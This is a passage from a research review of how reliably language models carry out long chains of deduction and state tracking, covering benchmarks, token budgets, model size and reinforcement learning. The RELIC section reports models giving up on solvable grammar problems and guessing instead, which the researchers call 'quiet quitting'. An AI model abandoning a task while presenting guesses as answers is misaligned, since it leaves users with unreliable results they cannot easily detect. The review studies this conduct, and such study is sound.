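Models looked up words and added two numbers almost perfectly when each task was tested separately over many short turns. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the state up to date while doing other work.

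### Are long puzzles failures of execution?

Sinha and colleagues apply their distinction to Tower of Hanoi. The models in the Apple study made many correct moves before their first error, so they apparently had a correct plan but failed to carry it out.

Some later evidence supports this. *LEAD* (2026) reports that models execute long puzzles more reliably when they handle each step in isolation. Using the paper's version of this approach, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping up to size 13, which takes 195 moves by the formula given earlier. The Apple study's models failed at size 4, which takes 24. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but separating the steps would not fix an inability to plan.

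The experiment by Su and colleagues fits less well. A program kept track of the disks, so the models always had the current state, yet they did worse and kept returning to earlier positions. Choosing a good move from an unfamiliar position takes some planning, even when the model can state the whole procedure. The dictionary task avoids this problem by naming every step, so its results don't show how well models plan.

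### How deep is a long sum?

Summing 2,176 values takes more than 2,000 written steps but has an inference depth of only about 13, because a solver can look up all the values at once and add them in pairs. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer could in theory do this in parallel. A fixed number of layers is enough for lists of any length, so the six-word limit on direct answers reflects what those models had learned to do rather than what such networks can represent.

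Long runs on sums should therefore not count as deductive depth. They measure how many simple steps a model can write before it makes a mistake. Deep deduction also requires many correct steps, but each conclusion determines which rule the model can apply next, whereas the running total in a sum has no effect on which word comes next. A mistake in a chain of rules can thus send the model to the wrong place in the text.

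To address the objection, the researchers replaced the numbers with 2 × 2 matrices, whose product depends on their order. They note that theorists generally doubt that a fixed number of layers can multiply arbitrarily long lists of matrices. Models could not multiply even two matrices when answering directly, but they did much better when they wrote out their reasoning. The failure at two is weak evidence about depth, though, because one such product already takes eight multiplications and four additions.

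Even when the order of the list is fixed, a solver can multiply neighbouring pairs of matrices at the same time, just as it can merge neighbouring rules, so the depth grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

### Swapping objects with reasoning on and off

A solver can combine swaps in the same way. Swapping A with B and then B with C amounts to one rearrangement of three boxes, and two such rearrangements combine into a single one. If a solver instead follows one object through the list, it can ignore any swap that doesn't move that object. With four boxes, about half of random swaps move a given object, so 300 swaps change its position about 150 times.

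Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 33 models on swaps of four objects. They asked for the final position of an object that the last swap had moved, and measured how many swaps it took before a model's accuracy fell to 50 percent or below. This is a lower threshold than 80 percent, especially since guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The table shows some of the results.

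| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 5 | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | at least 700 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | about 300, very uncertain |
| o1 | not tested | at least 302 |
| o3 | not tested | at least 400 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | at least 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 325 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 550 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 46 |
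| Claude Opus 4.5 | 131 | at least 328 |

"At least" marks models that reached the limit of 8,192 output tokens before wrong answers determined the result. These entries can't be used to rank the reasoning models, but the limit did not affect the two Gemini results, which suggest progress between generations.

With reasoning off, OpenAI's models made almost no progress from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, tracking between four and seven swaps. Dai and Fan tested 13 models with reasoning both on and off, and turning it on improved tracking in 12, by a median factor of 4.6.

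The higher numbers for Claude with reasoning off need careful interpretation because models could still write out their steps in the reply. The prompt asked for a single number, but the scoring also accepted replies that narrated the swaps and ended with the right number. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well in both modes, and why the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 reached 48 swaps when the original version had no reliable range.

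Models could still read the text when they lost track of the state. At and beyond their limits, they named the boxes in the last swap correctly in 89 percent of trials, and they answered 96 percent of questions correctly when the text stated the final positions. Their tracking accuracy beyond the limit was 20 percent, no better than guessing, so they failed to update the state.

A swap is also a very small step. In the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, where each step can move several of nine numbers in a grid, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent depth was only about nine steps.

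### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan designed the swap test to accompany a much larger experiment on counting. They gave 205 models a list such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items it contained. They lengthened the list one item at a time and again looked for the point where correct answers stopped being the majority.

The median limit was 50 items, and Claude Opus 4 had the highest, at 627. The median was 35 for models released in 2023, 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026, although the 2023 group contains only four models. Newer models sometimes did much worse than their predecessors. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 622, Opus 4.7 to 156 and Opus 5 to 132.

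Reasoning barely helped the 77 models tested with it on and off. The median change was zero, even though the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Dai and Fan argue that written notes are useful only if a model can connect them to a place in the text. After a swap, a model can write "red is in C" and go to the next line, but if it writes "40" after counting 40 identical letters, nothing distinguishes the forty-first letter from the others.

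The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. When they counted wrongly, they had often copied the list and counted their own copy, which could stop at a round number or run past the end of the original. The difficulty also depended on punctuation. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

In the May 2026 version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan concluded that models cannot stably carry out even simple learned rules. They were more cautious in the later version, where they added tests in which models execute hundreds of steps and accepted that counting may be neither necessary nor sufficient for long tasks.

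The slow growth in counting is poor evidence that reliable deductive depth has stalled, because the two tasks differ. A solver can count in parallel by dividing the list into groups, and the premises in a deduction normally have different words that a model can find again.

### Longer sequences in 2026

One of the tests that Dai and Fan added is the closest 2026 counterpart to the dictionary task. Models start with a number and apply a list of additions and subtractions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were still reliable at 320 changes, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost track after 276. Unlike in the dictionary task, the models didn't have to look up the numbers, and the threshold was again a simple majority. Since the lists stopped at 320, the results can't show whether any of the three would beat GPT-5's 2,176 on the original task.

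The same models followed shuffled chains of statements such as "river points to table". Each lookup depends on the previous one, as in a chain of if-then rules with one condition each. Claude Sonnet 5 followed 299 links, and the other two were still reliable at 320. Following a chain is better evidence of depth than computing a sum of the same length, although a model might find the end of a single chain more quickly by looking for a word that points to nothing.

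Models also processed up to 320 inputs to a machine with four states, using a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. All three models remained mostly correct. However, the number of inputs may overstate the depth of deduction. Unlike a swap, an input to this kind of machine can send two different states to the same next state, which erases the information about which one it was in. A few such inputs can make the beginning of the list irrelevant to the final state.

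Shortcuts are much less of a concern in the test from *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026). gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short code. MD5 scrambles four large numbers over 64 rounds, each of which depends on the result of the one before. No known simple rule replaces many rounds of MD5, whereas two swaps combine into another simple rearrangement.

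The model used tools for the arithmetic rather than working only in its own text. It had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy the current numbers from one call to the next. Only about 130 of these calls form a single dependent chain, because the model can look up the constants for each round without any earlier result.

With one service provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code were correct. If each call were equally likely to succeed, this would imply an accuracy of about 99.75 percent per call. That estimate is too high because it excludes another 71 runs that produced no code. The researchers aborted some of these during development, but others looped or stopped early. With a second provider, only 2 of 73 runs produced a code, and both codes were wrong.

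Pai and Xian also replaced the tools with further copies of the model, which did the arithmetic and took a majority vote of three. This could still produce a correct code, and when a run failed, it was usually because the main model had copied the state wrongly. Success also depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its separate reasoning channel at each call. Success collapsed when they removed that reasoning. Moving it into the model's visible messages did not help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls.

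## How does the amount of thinking allowed affect accuracy at a given depth?

Many of the tests described so far limited how many tokens a model could write, and some models stopped well short of the limit. Whether more thinking would have helped these models depends partly on how many tokens a correct solution takes.

### How many tokens a solution needs

In a simple chain of rules, a model writes one conclusion after another, so the number of tokens grows in proportion to depth. If each step takes c tokens and the budget is B tokens, the model can reach a depth of at most B/c.

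Search costs more. Suppose that b rules apply at every point, each leads somewhere different, and only one path reaches the goal. A solver that works forward through every path of up to d steps has to write

$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - b}{b - 1}$$

steps, so the number of tokens grows exponentially with depth. In Tower of Hanoi there is no need to search, but the list of moves itself doubles with each extra disk.

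The table shows the largest problem of each kind that fits within each of two token budgets, assuming 20 tokens per deductive step and 10 per Tower of Hanoi move.

| Problem | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of rules | 3,200 steps | 6,400 steps |
| 16 branches that never split again | 200 steps | 400 steps |
| Search with 2 choices at every step | 10 steps | 11 steps |
| Search with 3 choices at every step | 6 steps | 7 steps |
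| Tower of Hanoi | 12 disks | 13 disks |

Doubling the token budget doubles the depth a model can reach on a chain, but adds only one step of depth to a search that branches at every step. The search figures are worst cases. A solver that tries the right path early needs far fewer tokens, and one that works backward from the goal may not have to search.

On a chain, a model usually makes an error before it runs out of tokens. A model with a step accuracy of 99.9 percent has a 50 percent depth of 693 steps, which would take only about 14,000 tokens. Extra tokens can still help if the model uses them to find mistakes. Suppose a model with a step accuracy of 99 percent rechecks each step and corrects nine in ten of its errors without introducing new ones. Its step accuracy rises to 99.9 percent and its 50 percent depth rises from 69 to 693 steps, using about twice as many tokens per step.

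At a fixed depth, accuracy should stay near chance while the thinking budget is too small for the model to finish the deduction, rise once the budget is large enough, and level off when further checking finds no more errors.

### Changing the budget on the same puzzles

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied the thinking budget on a fixed set of 200 zebra puzzles, with grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. They estimate that filling one cell takes about 100 tokens, so an 8 × 8 grid takes about 6,400 if the solver never backtracks. The models could use up to 16,000 thinking tokens, plus 10,000 for the answer, which is ample for a direct solution but may not be enough for one that needs a lot of trial and error.

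The researchers asked Claude and the open models to think for up to a given number of tokens, and added phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high effort settings. Accuracy rose overall with the thinking budget for several models, including o3-mini and Claude Opus 4, although Opus 4's accuracy rose with a moderate amount of thinking, then fell, then recovered.

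For o3, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, the changes were within the margin of error. The paper's text describes a pronounced decline for R1, but its summary table lists it as noise. On the 8 × 8 grids, o3 did improve with more effort, possibly because these were the only puzzles without distracting clues.

In a second experiment, the models chose how long to think. Each model answered every puzzle five times, and the researchers ranked the five replies by length. Longer replies were less accurate, and the drop was largest for R1. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are prone to overthinking when they choose how long to reason.

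That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Ranking replies to the same puzzle rules out the explanation that harder puzzles produce longer replies. But a model that makes an early mistake will often run into a contradiction later and keep writing to resolve it, in which case the mistake caused the extra length. The longest replies fit this account, since they tested hypothesis after hypothesis, particularly when trying to resolve contradictions. The first experiment is better evidence about cause because the researchers set the budget, and it shows no general decline in accuracy.

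Extra thinking reduced accuracy more on a task with almost no depth. The prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no thinking, but as it thought for longer, it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers and its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent. On standard arithmetic problems, models stayed accurate however long they thought.

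### Turning thinking on and turning it up

In the tests from earlier sections, turning thinking on usually made a much bigger difference than raising the effort setting. Dai and Fan found that turning thinking on let the median model track 4.6 times as many swaps. When Juran and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b from low to high effort, its largest accuracy gain was only 9 percentage points, on proofs with 8 to 12 mandatory steps.

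This pattern makes sense if extra effort helps mainly at intermediate depths. The model already solved most of the short proofs, and it rarely found the longest ones even at high effort. The choice of model mattered far more than the effort setting, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors even at low effort.

Models can also do more without thinking than they once could. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found that the length of the tasks that models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. They measure length in time rather than in deductive steps, so this figure can't be converted into a depth of reliable deduction.

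One small study, *When Reasoning Collapses* (Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues, 2026), appears to show that written reasoning makes a strong model much less accurate. It tested GPT-5 on ProofWriter questions with two prompts, one asking for only the answer and one allowing intermediate steps.

| Prompt | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
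| Reasoning allowed | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages deserve little weight. The study used 100 ProofWriter questions across five depths, or about 20 at each. More importantly, a score of zero is much worse than guessing, and two other models scored zero under both prompts at every depth listed. The most likely explanation is that the researchers extracted or scored the answers incorrectly. GPT-4 averaged about 72 percent on ProofWriter in 2023 while writing out its reasoning, so it would be very surprising if GPT-5 could solve no depth-4 questions that way.

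The study also doesn't compare thinking with no thinking, because GPT-5 can think before it replies even when prompted for only a label.

### Grammars that require more and more work

Theory can sometimes predict how quickly a model's reasoning should grow. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if a given grammar can produce a given string of words. Each rule in the grammar replaces a symbol with either two other symbols or a word. For example, the rules S → A B, A → "red" and B → "ball" can turn the starting symbol S into "red ball" but not "ball red".

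A finished derivation is short. A string of 50 words takes 49 rules of the first kind and 50 of the second. Most of the work is in finding those rules, because the string doesn't show which words belong together. The standard method takes every stretch of the string, cuts it at every possible point and looks for a rule that joins the two parts. There are 20 cuts in a string of 5 words, 165 in a string of 10 and 20,825 in a string of 50. The solver may have to compare each cut with every rule, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the grammar and roughly to the cube of the string's length.

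Petty and colleagues tested eight models on 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules of each kind and strings of up to 50 words. The OpenAI models they tested date from spring 2025 or earlier. Guessing would score 50 percent. The best model, o3, scored 70 percent, followed by GPT-4.1-mini with 63, o4-mini with 59 and GPT-4.1 with 54. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but accuracy dropped quickly once strings reached somewhere between 5 and 15 words, and all the models were close to chance on the largest grammars.

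The number of tokens grew more slowly than the length of the string, when it should have grown faster. It peaked at about 10 percent of the models' token limits and then fell.

The researchers could read the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models and used GPT-5 to sort it into full derivations and guesses. Derivations became less common at about the string length where token use began to fall. The models turned to shortcuts, such as assuming that a long string was probably valid. GPT-5's sorting agreed with human judgements on 83 percent of 62 sampled replies, so the trend is more reliable than the exact proportions.

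OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token use followed the same curve. Petty and colleagues infer that these models also began to guess on problems they could have solved with a better strategy. The researchers call this guessing "quiet quitting".

This is a fair inference for strings of 10 or 15 words, but less so for the longest ones. With 500 rules and 20,825 cuts, the standard method could require about 10 million comparisons. A solver can often avoid most of these by skipping any cut where one part has already failed, but some of these problems may still need more text than a model can write, in which case guessing may be the best it can do.

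### Why models write less on harder problems

The reasoning models in the Apple study also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, and R1 wrote less on the hardest graphs from Rameshkumar and colleagues. There are three main explanations for the shorter outputs.

The first explanation is that models reach their token limit. This happens to the smaller Qwen models on long Prolog programs, for example, but it can't explain why token use falls well below the limit. Petty and colleagues set no limit of their own on OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.5 also stopped far below its limit on Prolog programs. A limit could still have an indirect effect if models have learned to avoid very long answers. One model, for example, cut short its list of Tower of Hanoi moves to save space.

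The second explanation is that models learn from training how long an answer should be. Under DeepSeek's method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts fail. It therefore isn't directly trained to persist on problems far beyond its ability, and has to rely on habits learned from problems it can sometimes solve.

If so, training on longer problems should help. *R-Horizon* (2025) describes a method of joining problems so that they depend on one another. Reinforcement learning on these joined problems improved accuracy on long sequences substantially more than training on single problems. It also raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 7.5 points. This fits the explanation, but the models may have improved by learning to keep better track of earlier results rather than by learning to persist.

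Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought can't be the only cause of the drop in token use, because the GPT-4.1 models are not reasoning models and their token use fell too. Training on ordinary text may contribute, since people seldom write out thousands of routine steps.

The third explanation is that models stop reasoning early when an easier answer is available. The best evidence comes from Tran and Saparov's citation graphs, where GPT-5.6 Luna wrote about half as much when it could answer "none of these". The papers and the paths between them stayed the same, so depth can't have caused the drop.

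Luna was also the only one of three models that clearly improved at high effort, which suggests that some of its errors come from giving up early. But if giving up early were the main cause of failure in models generally, higher effort should also have helped the other two, and helped gpt-oss-120b by more than a few points on the longest proofs.

The last two explanations are compatible. A model may stop reasoning early on problems that look long because similar attempts were rarely rewarded in training. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on problems of different lengths, then compare how long each copy reasons on the same new problems.

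### Steps that are easy one at a time

*LongCoT* (2026) contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic that experts designed to require very long thinking. Each has a short question and an answer that can be checked, but solving it means working through a network of interdependent steps, which takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The leading models can do each step on its own, but when the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8 percent of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1 percent.

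The benchmark's designers attribute the failures to the length of the reasoning. That could mean that models lose track of the plan, or simply that small errors accumulate. If a problem had 100 steps and every one had to be right, a model would score only 9.8 percent even if it got each step right 97.7 percent of the time. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to the current limit.

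Later results cover LongCoT-mini, a set of 500 easier problems with the same structure. GPT-5.2 solves 38.7 percent of these by itself. In *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab also ran GPT-5.2 inside a program that let it execute code and pass parts of a problem to further copies of a model. The table shows the percentage solved in each subject.

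| Method | All | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| With code and further model calls | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |

GPT-5.2's large gains in logic and chess come at least partly from writing code that solves the problem, so they are weak evidence of how deeply it can reason in its own text. It did worse in maths and computer science, often because its program tried to check every possibility and crashed.

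Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, read the failed attempts and write tips that explained how the problems were structured and warned against brute force. With these tips, the overall score rose to 65.6 percent. Some of that gain may not carry over to new problems, because the tips were based on mistakes made on the same test.

Zhang and Khattab also wrote similar tips for GPT-5.2 working alone, without code or further calls, but these generally made its results worse. They report that the model could then divide up the problem but still had trouble carrying out the plan in one long chain of thought. They give no scores for this comparison, but it suggests that a good plan and a large token budget are not enough if the model can't keep track of its intermediate results.

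## Did larger models, written-out reasoning or reinforcement learning add the depth?

All three added depth, but in different amounts, and their effects interact. Successive generations usually differ in all three, so the most useful comparisons vary one factor and hold the others nearly fixed.

### Size

Sinha and colleagues also ran their dictionary task over many turns of conversation. In each turn, the model gets one word and replies with only the new total. They compared Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion.

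All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. After that, larger models kept the total right for clearly more turns, and the benefit showed no sign of shrinking as the models grew. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy was the same on every turn, it was at most about 95.5 percent per turn.

Combining several answers from a smaller model did not reproduce the gain from size. Part of the gain came from larger models handling long conversations better. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier replies with correct ones, accuracy at turn 100 rose with model size and was almost perfect for three models with more than 200 billion parameters.

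Size helped much less in the single-reply version without written steps. Kimi K2 has more than 30 times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but neither model got past six words.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) roughly estimates how model size affects depth when models write out their steps. In its puzzles, models must put a row of items into a given order by swapping neighbours, and the depth is the smallest number of swaps that works. Accuracy fell to 50 percent at a depth of 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 20 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 28 for both Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. About ten times as many parameters therefore added 40 to 47 percent to that depth.

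In one curve that Guo and colleagues fit to these results, depth grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.16, so doubling the depth would take about 76 times as many parameters. That figure is only illustrative because the curve is based on four models. The larger models also have more and wider layers, and Guo and colleagues say they can't tell which of these differences matters. Still, a modest effect of size is consistent with the zebra puzzle results, where a 50-fold increase in parameters extended the range of solvable grids much less than reasoning training did.

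### More layers for direct answers

A developer can use extra parameters to make layers wider or to add more of them. When a model answers directly, the number of layers should matter more, because each layer allows one more round of computation. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* tests this with small networks trained from scratch on problems with up to 30 statements and depths up to 6.

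Each network learned both to answer directly and to write out a derivation first, so both scores come from the same weights. Zhang and colleagues had used two problem generators to expose BERT's shortcuts. The training problems came from one of these, and the test problems below came from the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 50.

| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written steps, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written steps, depth 7–12 |
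|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

With extra layers, direct answers did as well as written reasoning at the depths used in training. At greater depths, direct answers improved but still did worse than written reasoning. Small differences between rows mean little, since a 96-layer network did worse than the 64-layer one at depths 7 to 12.

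Extra width was a poor substitute for extra layers. An 8-layer network with four times as many attention heads, and roughly as many parameters as the 128-layer one, scored only 90.6 percent on direct answers up to depth 6 and 63.0 percent at greater depths.

Adding layers was also an inefficient way to increase depth. Models needed 48 layers before their direct answers stayed within one percentage point of written reasoning at every depth up to 6, probably because networks can't always use the shortcut of merging neighbouring rules. When every rule had one condition, the researchers could read the answer from inside an 8-layer network after a number of layers close to the logarithm of the depth, as expected if the network was merging rules. With three conditions per rule, the answer appeared only after about as many layers as the problem had steps.

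Merging rules with several conditions produces rules with even more conditions, so merging soon creates more work than it saves. Accuracy was also lower with more conditions. At depth 5, 4-layer networks answered 92 percent of questions correctly when rules had one condition but only 65 percent when rules had three.

Training on written steps mattered even for direct answers. When the researchers left derivations out of the training, adding layers did not improve direct answers. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers scored 66, 54 and 62 percent on them up to depth 6.

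### The same model with and without written steps

When general-purpose models answer directly, the depth to which they can reliably deduce is far smaller than their number of layers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* also tested open models with about 30 billion parameters on problems from both generators. The prompts differed only in the instruction at the end, which was to give either the answer alone or each step of the derivation.

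Qwen3-30B was tested on two sets of problems, each from a different generator. When it answered directly, its accuracy was no better than chance from depth 2 onward on the harder set and below 70 percent beyond depth 2 on the other. When it wrote out its steps, its accuracy stayed above 90 percent on both sets up to depth 6, where the test ended. If reliable means at least 80 percent accuracy after correcting for guessing, writing out the steps raised its reliable depth on the harder set from at most 1 to at least 6.

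This comparison holds size and weights fixed, but it doesn't completely separate the effect of written-out reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. Qwen3's developers had already used reinforcement learning to improve its written reasoning, so part of the gain may come from that training. Older models such as GPT-4, which didn't have that training, also gained from writing out their steps.

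The strongest models also manage only a few steps when they must answer immediately. GPT-5.4 could look ahead seven steps, and OpenAI's models could track four to seven swaps. These limits partly reflect the models' training, so they don't show the most that the models' layers could do. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 256 after training on graphs that gradually got harder.

### How much training does extra depth take?

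DeepSeek-R1 outperforms DeepSeek-V3 on graphs and long sums, but it also writes much more, so its lead combines the effects of written-out reasoning and reinforcement learning. ScaleLogic, a test built by Wang and colleagues, helps separate these effects because the model they trained on it writes out its reasoning both before and after training.

Training started with the non-thinking version of Qwen3-4B. In each step, the model made eight attempts at each of 256 problems. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it chose the right conclusion from four and put it in the required format, and 0 otherwise. Training used these rewards much as DeepSeek's method does.

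For each maximum depth D, they trained a separate model on problems spread evenly from depth 1 to D, and counted the training steps until it got 90 percent of new problems right. They repeated this for five versions of the logic, each of which adds one kind of expression to the last. In every version, the number of training steps T closely followed a power law:

$$T = a \cdot D^{\gamma}$$

If D doubles, T is multiplied by 2 to the power γ. The next table shows what this means for each version.

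| Rules can contain | Exponent γ | Training needed for twice the depth | Greatest depth trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "if … then" only | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 96 |
| also "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 28 |
| also "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times | 28 |
| also "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times | 20 |
| also "anyone who" | 2.60 | 6.1 times | 14 |

On plain chains, the model needed 12 training steps to reach the target for depths up to 16, 27 for depths up to 32, 53 for depths up to 64 and 80 for depths up to 96. Each additional link required about the same amount of training. With the richest rules, the model needed 98 training steps for depths up to 8 and 414 for depths up to 14.

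The richer rules require the model to track more at each level, such as several conditions to prove or alternatives to rule out. "Not" adds little because the model only has to track whether a statement is positive or negative.

Longer wording doesn't explain the difference. When Wang and colleagues padded the plain rules with phrases such as "and True" and "or False", which make the sentences look richer without changing their meaning, the exponent stayed near 1. Total text length doesn't explain it either, since plain problems with prompts of about 3,000 tokens took fewer training steps than the richest problems, whose prompts had 744 tokens.

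The exponents were similar on Qwen3-8B, a model twice as large. They ranged from 0.99 to 2.53, and each was slightly lower than the 4-billion-parameter model's exponent for the same version of the logic. The exponents for Ministral3-3B, a model from another family, followed the same order on the three versions tested.

There are three reasons to be careful with these numbers. The 90 percent target is an average over all depths up to D, so a model could reach it while scoring well below 90 percent at depth D itself. Each training step also takes more computation on deeper problems, because both the problems and the answers are longer. The exponents for total computation range from 1.44 to 3.12, so doubling the depth takes between 2.7 and 8.7 times as much computation. The richest version covers only depths 4 to 14. A power law fits those results much better than an exponential curve, but Wang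 and colleagues present it only as a description of the depths they tested.

### Starting with shallow problems

The order of the training problems also affected how much training a given depth required. For rules with "and", Wang and colleagues compared their usual even mixture of depths with training on only the deepest problems, and with a curriculum that began with depths up to 8 and added four more levels whenever training accuracy reached 70 percent.

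Doubling the depth took 5.1 times as much training with only the deepest problems (the exponent was 2.36), 3.2 times as much with the mixture (1.70) and 2.5 times as much with the curriculum (1.33). With the richest rules, the curriculum lowered the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30.

Under the curriculum, long chains of thought appeared at about the same point in training regardless of the final depth. Under the other two methods, the models kept giving short answers for longer when the problems were deep, and their accuracy stayed low until their chains of thought grew longer.

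Lucky guesses probably contribute to this delay. A model that guesses among four conclusions has about a 90 percent chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Training then rewards the lucky attempts, even though their reasoning was no better than that of the others. On shallow problems, more of the correct answers come from sound reasoning, so training rewards sound reasoning more reliably.

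Training at one depth also helped at greater depths, up to a point. With the richest rules, the two models trained on the deepest problems stayed above chance until the test depth was about three times the greatest depth in training. They needed longer answers to do this, so the researchers raised the limit from about 8,000 to 33,000 tokens per answer.

### What the reward adds

A model could improve during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to the correctness of its answers, such as learning the required format. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained more copies of Qwen3-4B on the richest problems up to depth 8. They used the same number of training examples for each copy and changed only what the model learned from. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new ScaleLogic problems and on eight existing mathematics and science benchmarks.

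| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 49.4 |
| Reward for the right format only | 37 | 49.4 |
| Random reward | 32 | 48.1 |
| Reward for the right answer | 90 | 55.7 |
| Imitation of correct proofs | 97 | 24.1 |

Only the copies of the model that learned from correct answers or correct proofs made real progress on the deduction problems. The untrained model also wrote out its reasoning, so writing out reasoning was not enough on its own at these depths. But rewarding right answers also lengthened the average reply from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning came through longer writing.

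The model trained to imitate proofs did even better on ScaleLogic, and its correct replies averaged only about 7 statements. Correct replies from the model trained by reinforcement learning, which wrote out much of its search, averaged about 51. So neither reinforcement learning nor a long written search is essential for depth on a familiar kind of problem. However, imitation halved the model's average score on the other benchmarks.

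The reasoning learned from rewards was mostly sound. An automated prover checked about 89,000 statements from replies with correct answers and found that 95 percent of them followed from the premises. In 89 percent of these replies, the chosen conclusion followed from statements the model had already made.

Training on problems with richer logic improved the model more on other benchmarks. After training on the richest problems up to depth 14, the model's benchmark average reached 60.1 percent, while training on plain chains never raised it much above 52. Even at depth 8, the richest training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about zebra puzzles from 65 to 75 percent. These benchmarks don't control inference depth, so the gains show that the training helped on other tasks, but not how much deeper the model could reason on them.

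### New ability or more reliable ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, or only makes them succeed more often on problems they could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model many attempts at every problem.

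The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when a problem counted as solved if any of many attempts succeeded. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the kinds of solution that the trained models used. They conclude that training made good solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all.

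Both results can be true. Suppose the original model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the trained model always solves 80 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 80 percent and the original about 5 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model solves nearly all of them, while the trained model still solves 80 percent.

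*ProRL* (2025), by a team at NVIDIA, argues that the training in such comparisons was too short and too narrow. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and took measures to stop it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original model had been weak, which would help explain why studies of familiar mathematics problems find smaller gains.

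Studies of composed skills test depth more directly. They join problems that a model can already solve into chains where each answer feeds into the next, so the main new difficulty is getting the whole sequence right. R-Horizon found that training on such chains helped more than training on single problems. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) trained on chains of school-level mathematics problems that grew longer during training. The gains on long chains remained when the models had many attempts, which Motwani and colleagues take as evidence that the model had learned new ways to reason.

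*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* instead reports a result that favours the sceptical view. The reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used barely improved the paper's small networks on unfamiliar problems, even with extra rewards for correct intermediate steps. But earlier training had already brought the networks to near-perfect accuracy on the problems used for reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement.

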